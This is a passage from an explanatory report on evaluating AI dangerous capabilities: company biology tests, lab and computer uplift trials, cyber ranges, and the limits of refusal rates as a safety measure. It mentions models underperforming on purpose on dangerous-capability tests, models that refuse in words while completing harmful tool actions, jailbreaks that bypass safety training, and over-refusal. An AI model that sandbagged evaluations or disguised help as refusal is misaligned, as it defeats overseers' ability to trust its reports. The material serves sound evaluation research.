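Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological testing. Automatically graded tests with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could interpret only these tests, because the companies gave so little detail about the others. Ho and Berg found nothing published by four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) about whether they tested for biological risk.

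Anthropic published more than anyone else, but its report on Claude Opus 4 still left out details that readers needed to interpret the results. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some of them with the model's help. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that, or 125%. Perhaps the scale went above 100%, but the report did not give its range, and Anthropic did not publish the rubric. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but they doubt that the scale's range is one of them.

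Other company reports from 2025 have a gap between the scores and the conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model was close to saturating one of four biology tests and matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below its threshold, or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, it stated that the new models were below the LAB-Bench threshold and left out the warning.

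These companies used the argument from a low score, but their scores were not low. The models may well have been safe to release for reasons that the companies knew but did not publish, but a reader could not tell that from the tests. OpenAI's more recent report on Astra is better in this respect because it gives indicative thresholds.

### The steps that written tests leave out

People who doubt that language models will lead to biological attacks tend to point to the physical steps. Ho and Berg discuss two of these. One is bodily skill, such as steady and practised handling of cells, which nobody can learn from a written answer. The other is infrastructure, since a virology laboratory is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. The evaluations companies published in 2025 hardly addressed either.

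Ho and Berg do not find these objections decisive. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses mention hands-on skill but do not treat it as much more important than the other obstacles. Many people already have access to a laboratory, and some people who worry about AI say an attacker might not need one.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a stronger version of this objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They describe a "biorisk chain" in which someone who intends harm forms an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, makes a live organism from the data, grows and tests it, and spreads it. Access to information helps mostly with the early stages. They knew of no empirical study that connected information from a language model with success at the later ones. They recommend analysing the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, and not only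 a model's knowledge of biology.

This is a sound criticism of any argument that goes straight from a high test score to danger. Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion relied partly on a few small trials that found no statistically significant benefit from having a model, and it concerned models far weaker than those of 2026. The point about the chain still applies because it does not depend on how good the models are.

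Peppin and colleagues mention an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials, which shows that the bottleneck is not the same for everyone. Suppose that one of these people has a 0.80 chance of getting the materials and a 0.70 chance of making the agent, with the other two steps as in the first row of the table. The overall chance without AI is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 14%. If a model raises the chance of completing the first step to 0.95, the overall chance becomes 26.6%. It has nearly doubled, as it did for the person in the table, but the increase is 12.6 percentage points instead of 2.7. The same test score can therefore correspond to very different amounts of added danger, depending on who uses the model.

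### Where tests stand among other evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds to critics who ask why anyone bothers with tests that do not measure the real obstacles. It ranks types of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, capability tests, trials in which people do real laboratory work with and without AI, and actual attacks and near misses. The essay compares capability tests to experiments on cells in drug development, which come between a theory of how a drug works and a trial in patients.

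Much of the case for capability tests is about cost. Developing a test takes tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large laboratory trial takes millions, so researchers might repeat the trial once a year while companies release new models every few weeks or months. SecureBio makes such tests and so has an interest in defending them, but it acknowledges that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. It also points out that a company could train a model to do worse on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability continued to grow.

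SecureBio's firmest claim about tests is that they can rule out risks. If a model does badly despite a serious effort to get its best performance, and clearly lacks some necessary knowledge, we can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. SecureBio adds that wrongly judging a model safe would be far worse than a false alarm.

That asymmetry affects how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose that safeguards cost C, that they would prevent a loss of L if the model is dangerous, and that the chance of its being dangerous is p. Then the safeguards are worth having when

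p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If the loss is a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, they are justified whenever the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example, a model that failed a well-run test had a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so the company could do without the safeguards. If the test was badly run, the chance was 11% and the company needed them. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and the company needs the safeguards even if the model fails the well-run test.

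This helps to explain how Ho and Berg could find no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, yet still think Anthropic was largely right to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous. The saturated tests supported that claim, and evidence can justify a precaution even when it is too weak to show that a danger has risen.

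The same tests would not justify every use people have wanted to make of them. A government would need to know about the other steps in the chain to estimate how many more attacks to expect, or to decide whether to spend its money on AI safeguards or on controlling laboratory supplies. Peppin and colleagues are right that scores do not provide information about those steps.

### Hacking exercises and real targets

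With hacking, evaluators can test more of the chain, because all of it takes place on computers. They can also compare their tests with real attacks, which happen every day.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between finding a software flaw and building an exploit for it. An attacker has to find a flaw, such as a line of code that can be used to corrupt a computer's memory, and then build an exploit by working out the exact input that turns the flaw into control of the machine. Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. In April 2026, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

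Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they had looked at results for an early version and partly because the tests they relied on were nearly saturated. Newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench, showed the gap between the two models.

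These exercises do some of an attacker's work for the model. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws. The evaluators describe each flaw to the model and switch off the standard defences. A high score shows that the model can build exploits under those conditions, but not that it could have found the flaws or got past the defences. In another test, CyberGym, models must crash a program using one particular flaw from a collection of 1,507. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make this requirement clear enough. The best models crash the program more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts, so some of the failures under the official scoring may come from models that crashed the program using a different flaw.

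The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests that are closer to a whole attack. In these cyber ranges, a model has to find and carry out a long sequence of steps in a simulated network without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks, where the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and significant improvement on the multi-step simulations. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

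Even so, the ranges are easier than most real targets. According to AISI's paper on the ranges, quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, nobody defends the network during an attack, and a model loses no marks for setting off alarms. In effect, this sets the chance of evading defenders to 1. If a model completes an undefended network 30% of the time and would evade a real security team 20% of the time, its chance against the defended version is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. Nobody knows how often Mythos Preview would evade a real security team, and the journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

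An undefended range is a very good test for ruling out danger, because a model that cannot take over a network when nobody is watching is very unlikely to do it when somebody is. The older models' complete failure on "Cooling Tower" was therefore reassuring. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts removed that reassurance, but we cannot infer from them how it would do against a bank's defended network.

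### Finding flaws in real software

Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code, so it looked at the software industry. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The jump coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million of free use for organisations in Project Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The count therefore shows that AI can find many real flaws, but not how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models on a fixed budget.

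The software library curl provides a rough check on this, because its code is among the most heavily examined in the world and its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanning service that leaves maintainers to check its reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, says that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the reports they assessed, while Anthropic's public ledger of flaws gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%. The two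 figures do not contradict each other, because they come from different procedures and curl is an unusually hard place to find new flaws. But anyone who used the 94.2% figure to forecast how useful the scanner would be to a well-kept project would have badly overestimated it.

### What the field figures can validate

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate count had 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Yet the share that attackers are known to have exploited stayed at about 1.4%.

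If the share of recorded flaws that are exploited stays constant while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws also grows, so a constant share doesn't show that the alarming test scores were a false alarm. VulnCheck's 1.4% corresponds to 1,363 exploited flaws in less than eleven months, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in all of 2025. If the company counted both in the same way, that is an increase of 54%. Other lists also show exploitation rising, though more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Cisco Talos found a 105% rise in recorded flaws in a year and a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws.

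The share was not constant over a longer period either. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attacks can increase even as the share falls, because AI tools can raise the total by thousands of flaws that no attacker would bother with. The share also lags behind events, because half of the flaws that attackers exploit are first exploited more than about 80 days after being recorded, and many of the flaws recorded in the autumn had not been on record that long.

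These figures test the simple forecast that attacks will increase in proportion to the number of flaws people find. So far, they have not increased in that proportion. Anyone who expects a model's skill at finding flaws to cause a matching rise in attacks therefore needs to explain why attackers were limited by how many flaws they could find, since the evidence suggests that most were not limited by this.

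The speed of attacks may be a better field measure of skill at building exploits. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's median time from the publication of a flaw to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation more to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks than to a flood of previously unknown flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they think attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and work backwards to the flaw. This is what one would expect if the exploit tests measure something real, but it is weak support because nobody knows which models the attackers used, or how many attackers would have been as quick without one.

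None of the figures can validate a particular model's score. Validation would take a set of models with known scores and a record of the damage people did with each. The field figures combine the effects of every model, older tools and defenders' work. A flaw counts as exploited whether it let someone into one computer or a million, and the figures exclude attacks that nobody detected.

The defenders' work makes the figures especially hard to interpret. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers have exploited two, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But Anthropic or its partners found and reported these flaws so that someone could fix them. Attackers may rarely exploit them because the flaws were of little use, or because defenders reached them first. The figures also can't show what attackers could have done with the same model, because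 they cover real attacks during a year when Anthropic's access limits and safeguards were there to prevent that.

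## Whether biology test scores predict what people can do with AI

Researchers have no real attacks to check biology tests against, but they can test whether people with a model complete a difficult biology task more often than people without one. Two teams did this with models from mid-2025, one using tasks on computers and the other using tasks in a working laboratory. The models greatly helped novices with the computer tasks but made no measurable difference to how many people finished the laboratory tasks.

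### Measuring uplift

Uplift is a comparison between two groups who attempt the same task under the same conditions, except that only one of them has the AI model. The other, the control group, usually has the internet. There are two main ways to express it:

difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI.

If 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, the difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 3. The difference gives the extra successes per hundred attempts, so it is closer to the expected harm. The ratio makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it can be large even when success remains very rare. Some studies report an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this example, the odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, so the odds ratio is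 about 3.9. Readers easily mistake the odds ratio for the ordinary ratio, which is closer to 1.

Uplift is a more direct measure of what people can do with AI than a model's own test score. Predicting this from the score requires assuming that users will think of the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out correct advice, whereas an uplift study tests whether they do. The control group shows how much of this people could have done with a search engine.

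### Test questions answered with a model's help

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer-based trial, which recruited two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months on multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on long coding and design problems, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Most of this second group did one problem, either with AI or without it. The eight sets of tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. People with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

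AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4, which is still a large effect. On the virology test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the experts' 0.222. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

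AI did not help on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. Novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that participants therefore only had to read the right source, not find it. That would mean the control group already had much of what the models could have offered. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the result is hard to interpret.

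The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, models scored 0.492 and assisted novices 0.253. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Many novices would have done better by copying the best model's answer. On a test about human pathogens, however, the assisted novices' 0.413 matched the models' average of 0.411. Assisted novices therefore achieved anywhere from about half of the models' score to all of it, even though both answered the same questions. They clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. A few participants had found some of those questions online.

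Zhang and colleagues also write that 89.6% of the participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. But they counted everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, which may include people who had trouble and didn't write about it, so the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the laboratory trial, held at the nonprofit Active Site in the summer of 2025, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and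 nobody was allowed to help them.

The core workflow consisted of three tasks that together imitate the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. These were the results:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

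Only nine people completed all three tasks, five without AI and four with it. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference (AI minus no AI) of −9.9 to 6.9. The interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, one or two more can change the ratio a lot. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have been 1.18.

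Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With the kind of test they had planned, 90% power to tell a success rate of p without AI from one of q with it requires about

8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people in each group. They had assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group is enough. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the number of people who finished.

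Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

To make better use of the sparse results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core workflow. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. For the whole core workflow, the estimated ratio was 1.32. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is better treated as a reasonable guess than as a finding.

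The progress through intermediate steps matters because a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. Still, getting further is not always a sign of doing better. In the DNA task, people with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the others, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The tasks were also linked, because people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Of those who had done so, 14 of 53 with AI and 9 of 42 without went on to produce it. That is a ratio of about 1.23, so some of the AI group's lead on the last task came from its lead on the first. (Random assignment no longer protects this comparison, since the people who got that far may have differed in other ways.)

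Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result for all three tasks gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect. There were nine successes, too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

### Comparing the trials

The two trials used much the same models, so differences between models cannot explain much of the gap. Low power explains only part of it. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory workflow by 4.16, as Zhang and colleagues estimated, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, above the roughly 17% at the top of the laboratory trial's interval. The low end of their estimate, 2.63, would give about 16%, which is harder to exclude.

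The samples differed too. The multiple-choice and short-answer results came from only ten people, each answering many questions, so they are better evidence about the questions than about how other novices would do. Half the laboratory participants were studying or had studied a biological science, though none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They may have been better than the philosophers at finding biology information online.

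But the biggest difference was in what counted as success. A wrong answer on a test loses the marks for only one question, but a workflow succeeds only if every essential step is right, so the chances multiply, as in the four-step attack. If a model gives correct advice on 90% of decisions and the task has ten essential ones, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%. Trying again mainly helps people who realise which decision was wrong.

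Novices may struggle to get as much help from a model as its benchmark score suggests it can give. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. A model's score therefore shows what it can do for someone who already knows how to describe the problem. A novice has to work out what to ask and may not recognise an incomplete or incorrect reply.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

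People who had doubted the danger could take the trial as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet. Better models would remove that second obstacle, but they might not make up for a lack of tacit knowledge.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They began with a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, which was to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and a method for joining them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original trial coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 of those 56 people (21%) went on to succeed, so it looked as though most people had failed at carrying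 out the task despite knowing what to do.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. This left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

The trial defined the step as requesting the correct materials, and 56 people did that, so the original coding was accurate under that definition. It became misleading only when someone took the request as evidence of what people understood or used. Automated tests have the same gap between what is measured and what researchers want to know, and here it occurred in the trial they were using to check those tests.

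Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on step could be "as high as 41%", and they are right to be cautious. With only 29 people, a 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%, and the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in general. If the other 31 had received good advice and then succeeded just as often, the AI group would have had about 25 successes, or 32% of its 77 people, compared with 18.4% in the internet group. That is an optimistic estimate of what better advice would have achieved. We also can't tell from the recount alone why people with AI did no better than people without it, because we would need to know how often the internet group used a workable plan.

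The conversations suggest that the models were part of the obstacle, since they frequently gave incorrect advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better, so at least part of the obstacle was temporary. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their high scores on questions about planning this kind of DNA work, but those scores did not predict how the models would perform when novices asked the questions.

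Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge more directly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that people use the term both for basic manual techniques, which someone can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, and for diagnosing failures that no manual describes, which takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but think that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. They also think that security experts rely too much on the public's lack of laboratory experience.

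The trial gives this view some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the novices without AI managed it on their own. Assembling DNA, the task with the most computer work, was much harder. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some of this better by watching than by reading. Jia and colleagues also point to the thousands of students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year, but those students often have teachers, unlike the trial's participants. Growing ordinary cells is also very different from making a weapon. The evidence supports the claim that some laboratory skills are easier than people assumed, but it is much weaker on whether those skills are enough to make a weapon.

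### The trial as a criterion

An uplift trial is also a measurement, so it can mismeasure the danger in the same ways as a test. Several features of the Active Site trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a laboratory and all the materials, and Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Other features made success harder. Participants had only about 156 hours, could not ask anyone for help and were not supposed to study outside the sessions.

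A well-equipped laboratory helps both groups, so it distorts the measured uplift only if AI would have been more or less useful for the work left out of the trial than for the work included. For example, a model might be very good at helping someone find suppliers, but the trial would not have measured this.

The participants' skill with AI may have mattered more. One of the trial's organisers, writing about its lessons for METR, explains that such a trial measures the combined effect of a model's abilities and people's ability to use them. Everyone had four hours of training with AI beforehand, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used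 the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have improved the results.

If participants use the AI poorly, a trial can understate how much the model could help, just as poor prompting can in an automated test. A null result therefore cannot rule out that the model helps people who use it better, or trained biologists, who could apply its advice better and spot more of its errors. METR's essay notes that the trial directly addressed only novices, and that trials with expert teams will be harder to organise because there are fewer people to recruit and success at novel work is harder to define.

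A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how much results depend on the choice of task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task involving harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical check found the intended product in only three of the AI group's samples and two of the internet-only group's.

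With five people in each group, these numbers could easily be due to chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which narrows any gap between the groups. The pilot is more useful for its advice about choosing a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one with high "resolution", meaning that few or no people can complete it without AI, because AI can't raise the success rate much if most of the control group already succeeds. Their own task was too easy. The Active Site workflow met this standard, but it was so hard that hardly anyone could finish it with AI either. A good task is one that very few people can complete without AI but some can complete with it.

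They also recommend dividing the work into segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. This would have produced more information about virus production in the Active Site trial, where people who could not grow cells never got to try it. They argue that uplift studies should also give up on statistical significance and describe in detail how people use the models. Such detail was valuable in the reanalysis, where the notebooks revealed a cause of failure that could not be seen in the success rates. But description cannot replace a decent-sized control group. Without one, nobody can tell whether the people who followed bad advice would have done any better with a search engine.

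The trial shows that high benchmark scores did not guarantee large uplift in 2025. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not fully establish whether scores predict uplift, because participants could use any of the models and switch between them, which produces one estimate for all the models together. To find out whether models with higher scores give more uplift, researchers would have to compare several models separately. The power calculation suggests they would need hundreds of people for each model, unless success became much more common.

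Trials also take time, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The METR essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies would keep using to test models released between trials. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench, and says skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money. The plan would work only for releases that a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs itself. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, so the best laboratory evidence was more than a year behind the technology.

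### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts for completing the core workflow were:

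| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. Their median forecast with AI was about 1.3 times their median forecast without it, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians need not be the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind. The virologists seem to have greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but they expected AI to make a fairly modest proportional difference, which is close to what the pooled analysis found.

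Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. So they expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk. It makes sense that the risk would rise by a smaller factor than the success rate, because an outbreak also depends on people's intentions and on steps that the trial left out, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI.

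This is the only figure here that connects uplift to actual harm, and it is based entirely on opinion. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers about the outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After hearing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast in the second survey was that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Respondents made that forecast before the notebooks showed how many trial participants had been following a plan that could not work.

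## Refusal rate and harmlessness

A model's refusal rate on dangerous requests does not reliably measure its harmlessness, although developers and researchers often use it that way because the danger of a model's abilities depends partly on what it will agree to do. A model that refuses almost nothing may still give no dangerous help, and a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, since it may be refusing nearly everything.

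### Refusal, compliance, harmful assistance and harmlessness

A refusal is a response that declines a request, and compliance is an attempt to carry it out. Harmful assistance is a response or action that makes it materially easier for someone to do harm. Harmlessness is a model's tendency not to cause or assist harm, across all the requests and situations that arise in use.

Suppose evaluators send dangerous requests to five models and read only the words of the replies:

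| What the model does | Refusal rate | Dangerous help |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request, dangerous or not | 100% | None |
| Tries everything but gets the dangerous parts wrong | 0% | None so far |
| Warns about the risks, then gives the instructions | 0% | A lot |
| Gives safe general information and leaves out the rest | 0% | Little or none |
| Declines in words while doing the task with a tool | 100% | A lot |

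Researchers have found real models that come close to each of these. Even the model that refuses everything can do harm through over-refusal (turning down requests that are safe to answer), for example when someone asks how to recognise an overdose.

### The argument from refusals

People who infer harmlessness from a refusal rate rely on four premises:

1. When the scorer records a refusal, the model has given no help.
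2. When the scorer records anything else, the model has given real help.
3. A model that refuses on the test will also refuse when people word the request differently or give it tools.
4. The test prompts would lead to harm if the model answered them.
5. Therefore, the more a model refuses, the more harmless it is.

The first two premises can be put in numbers. For any model,

rate of harmful assistance = refusal rate × a + (1 − refusal rate) × b,

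where a is the share of recorded refusals that give dangerous help and b is the same share for all other responses. The argument assumes that a is 0 and b is 1. Suppose a really is 0. A model that refuses 90% of the prompts, with b at 0.80, gives dangerous help 8% of the time. A model that refuses only 50%, with b at 0.04, gives it 2% of the time.

### Refusals that come with help

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) looks at models that could call a tool to retrieve information. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model made the call and then followed it with a genuine refusal in the same turn. This figure is a share of harmful calls, not of refusals. An evaluator who read only the text would have recorded a refusal in each of these cases. The harm depends on the tool. A search may do no harm if the model doesn't share the results, but an email can't be taken back once it is sent.

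Late refusals cause a similar difficulty. In *SAFEARENA*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) gave older models harmful tasks on imitations of ordinary websites, such as a forum and a shop, and sorted the attempts into immediate refusals, refusals after starting, failed attempts and completed tasks. Human graders found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.8% of the tasks immediately and 45.1% only after starting. The combined refusal rate of about 64% does not show what the model had done before it stopped.

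A scorer can also record a refusal when the model did not refuse. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with requests in disguised text. They told their judge model to count a response as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. One annotator's labels implied that 63% of the recorded refusals were of this kind, and the other's implied 49%. Such responses give no help, so they do not violate the first premise, but they are not evidence that the model would decline a request it understood.

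### Compliance that gives no help

Jailbreak researchers encountered problems with the second premise early. By 2024, many papers claimed success rates of nearly 100%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) showed that the usual scoring methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. It also found that jailbreaks that bypass a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it stops refusing but answers badly. A workshop version of the paper adds that low-quality responses contributed most to the overestimate.

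Counting non-refusals can make an empty answer count as a harmful one. The StrongREJECT benchmark addressed this in two ways. Its prompts call for specific harmful information, which makes an empty answer easier to spot, and its automated scorer measures how useful the response would be to someone with the forbidden aim. The problem persists, although StrongREJECT was a clear improvement on counting non-refusals and later researchers have built on it.

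In September 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a judge model in their own work was measuring compliance rather than jailbreak success. The judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a jailbreak had succeeded. As a check, they gave it harmless requests in ordinary text, along with the models' replies. These exchanges contained no attack, yet the judge flagged between 61% and 70% of them as successful jailbreaks, depending on the model. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported was within a percentage point of one minus the refusal rate. The researchers decided that none of their attack-success figures were fit to report. They tested one judge with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result does not show that every binary judge has this fault, but other evaluators can easily run the same check.

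Older models often tried to carry out harmful requests but failed. In the SafeArena tests, human graders found that Qwen-2-VL-72B refused 0.7% of the harmful tasks, completed 22.2%, and tried and failed at the other 77.1%. To separate unwillingness from lack of skill, Tur and colleagues paired each harmful task with a similar safe one. They then calculated how often a model that completed the safe task did not complete the paired harmful one. GPT-4o refused 31.4% of the harmful tasks and scored 31.7 out of 100 on this measure. Llama-3.2-90B refused only 11.4% but scored slightly higher, at 34.0.

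### Science agents

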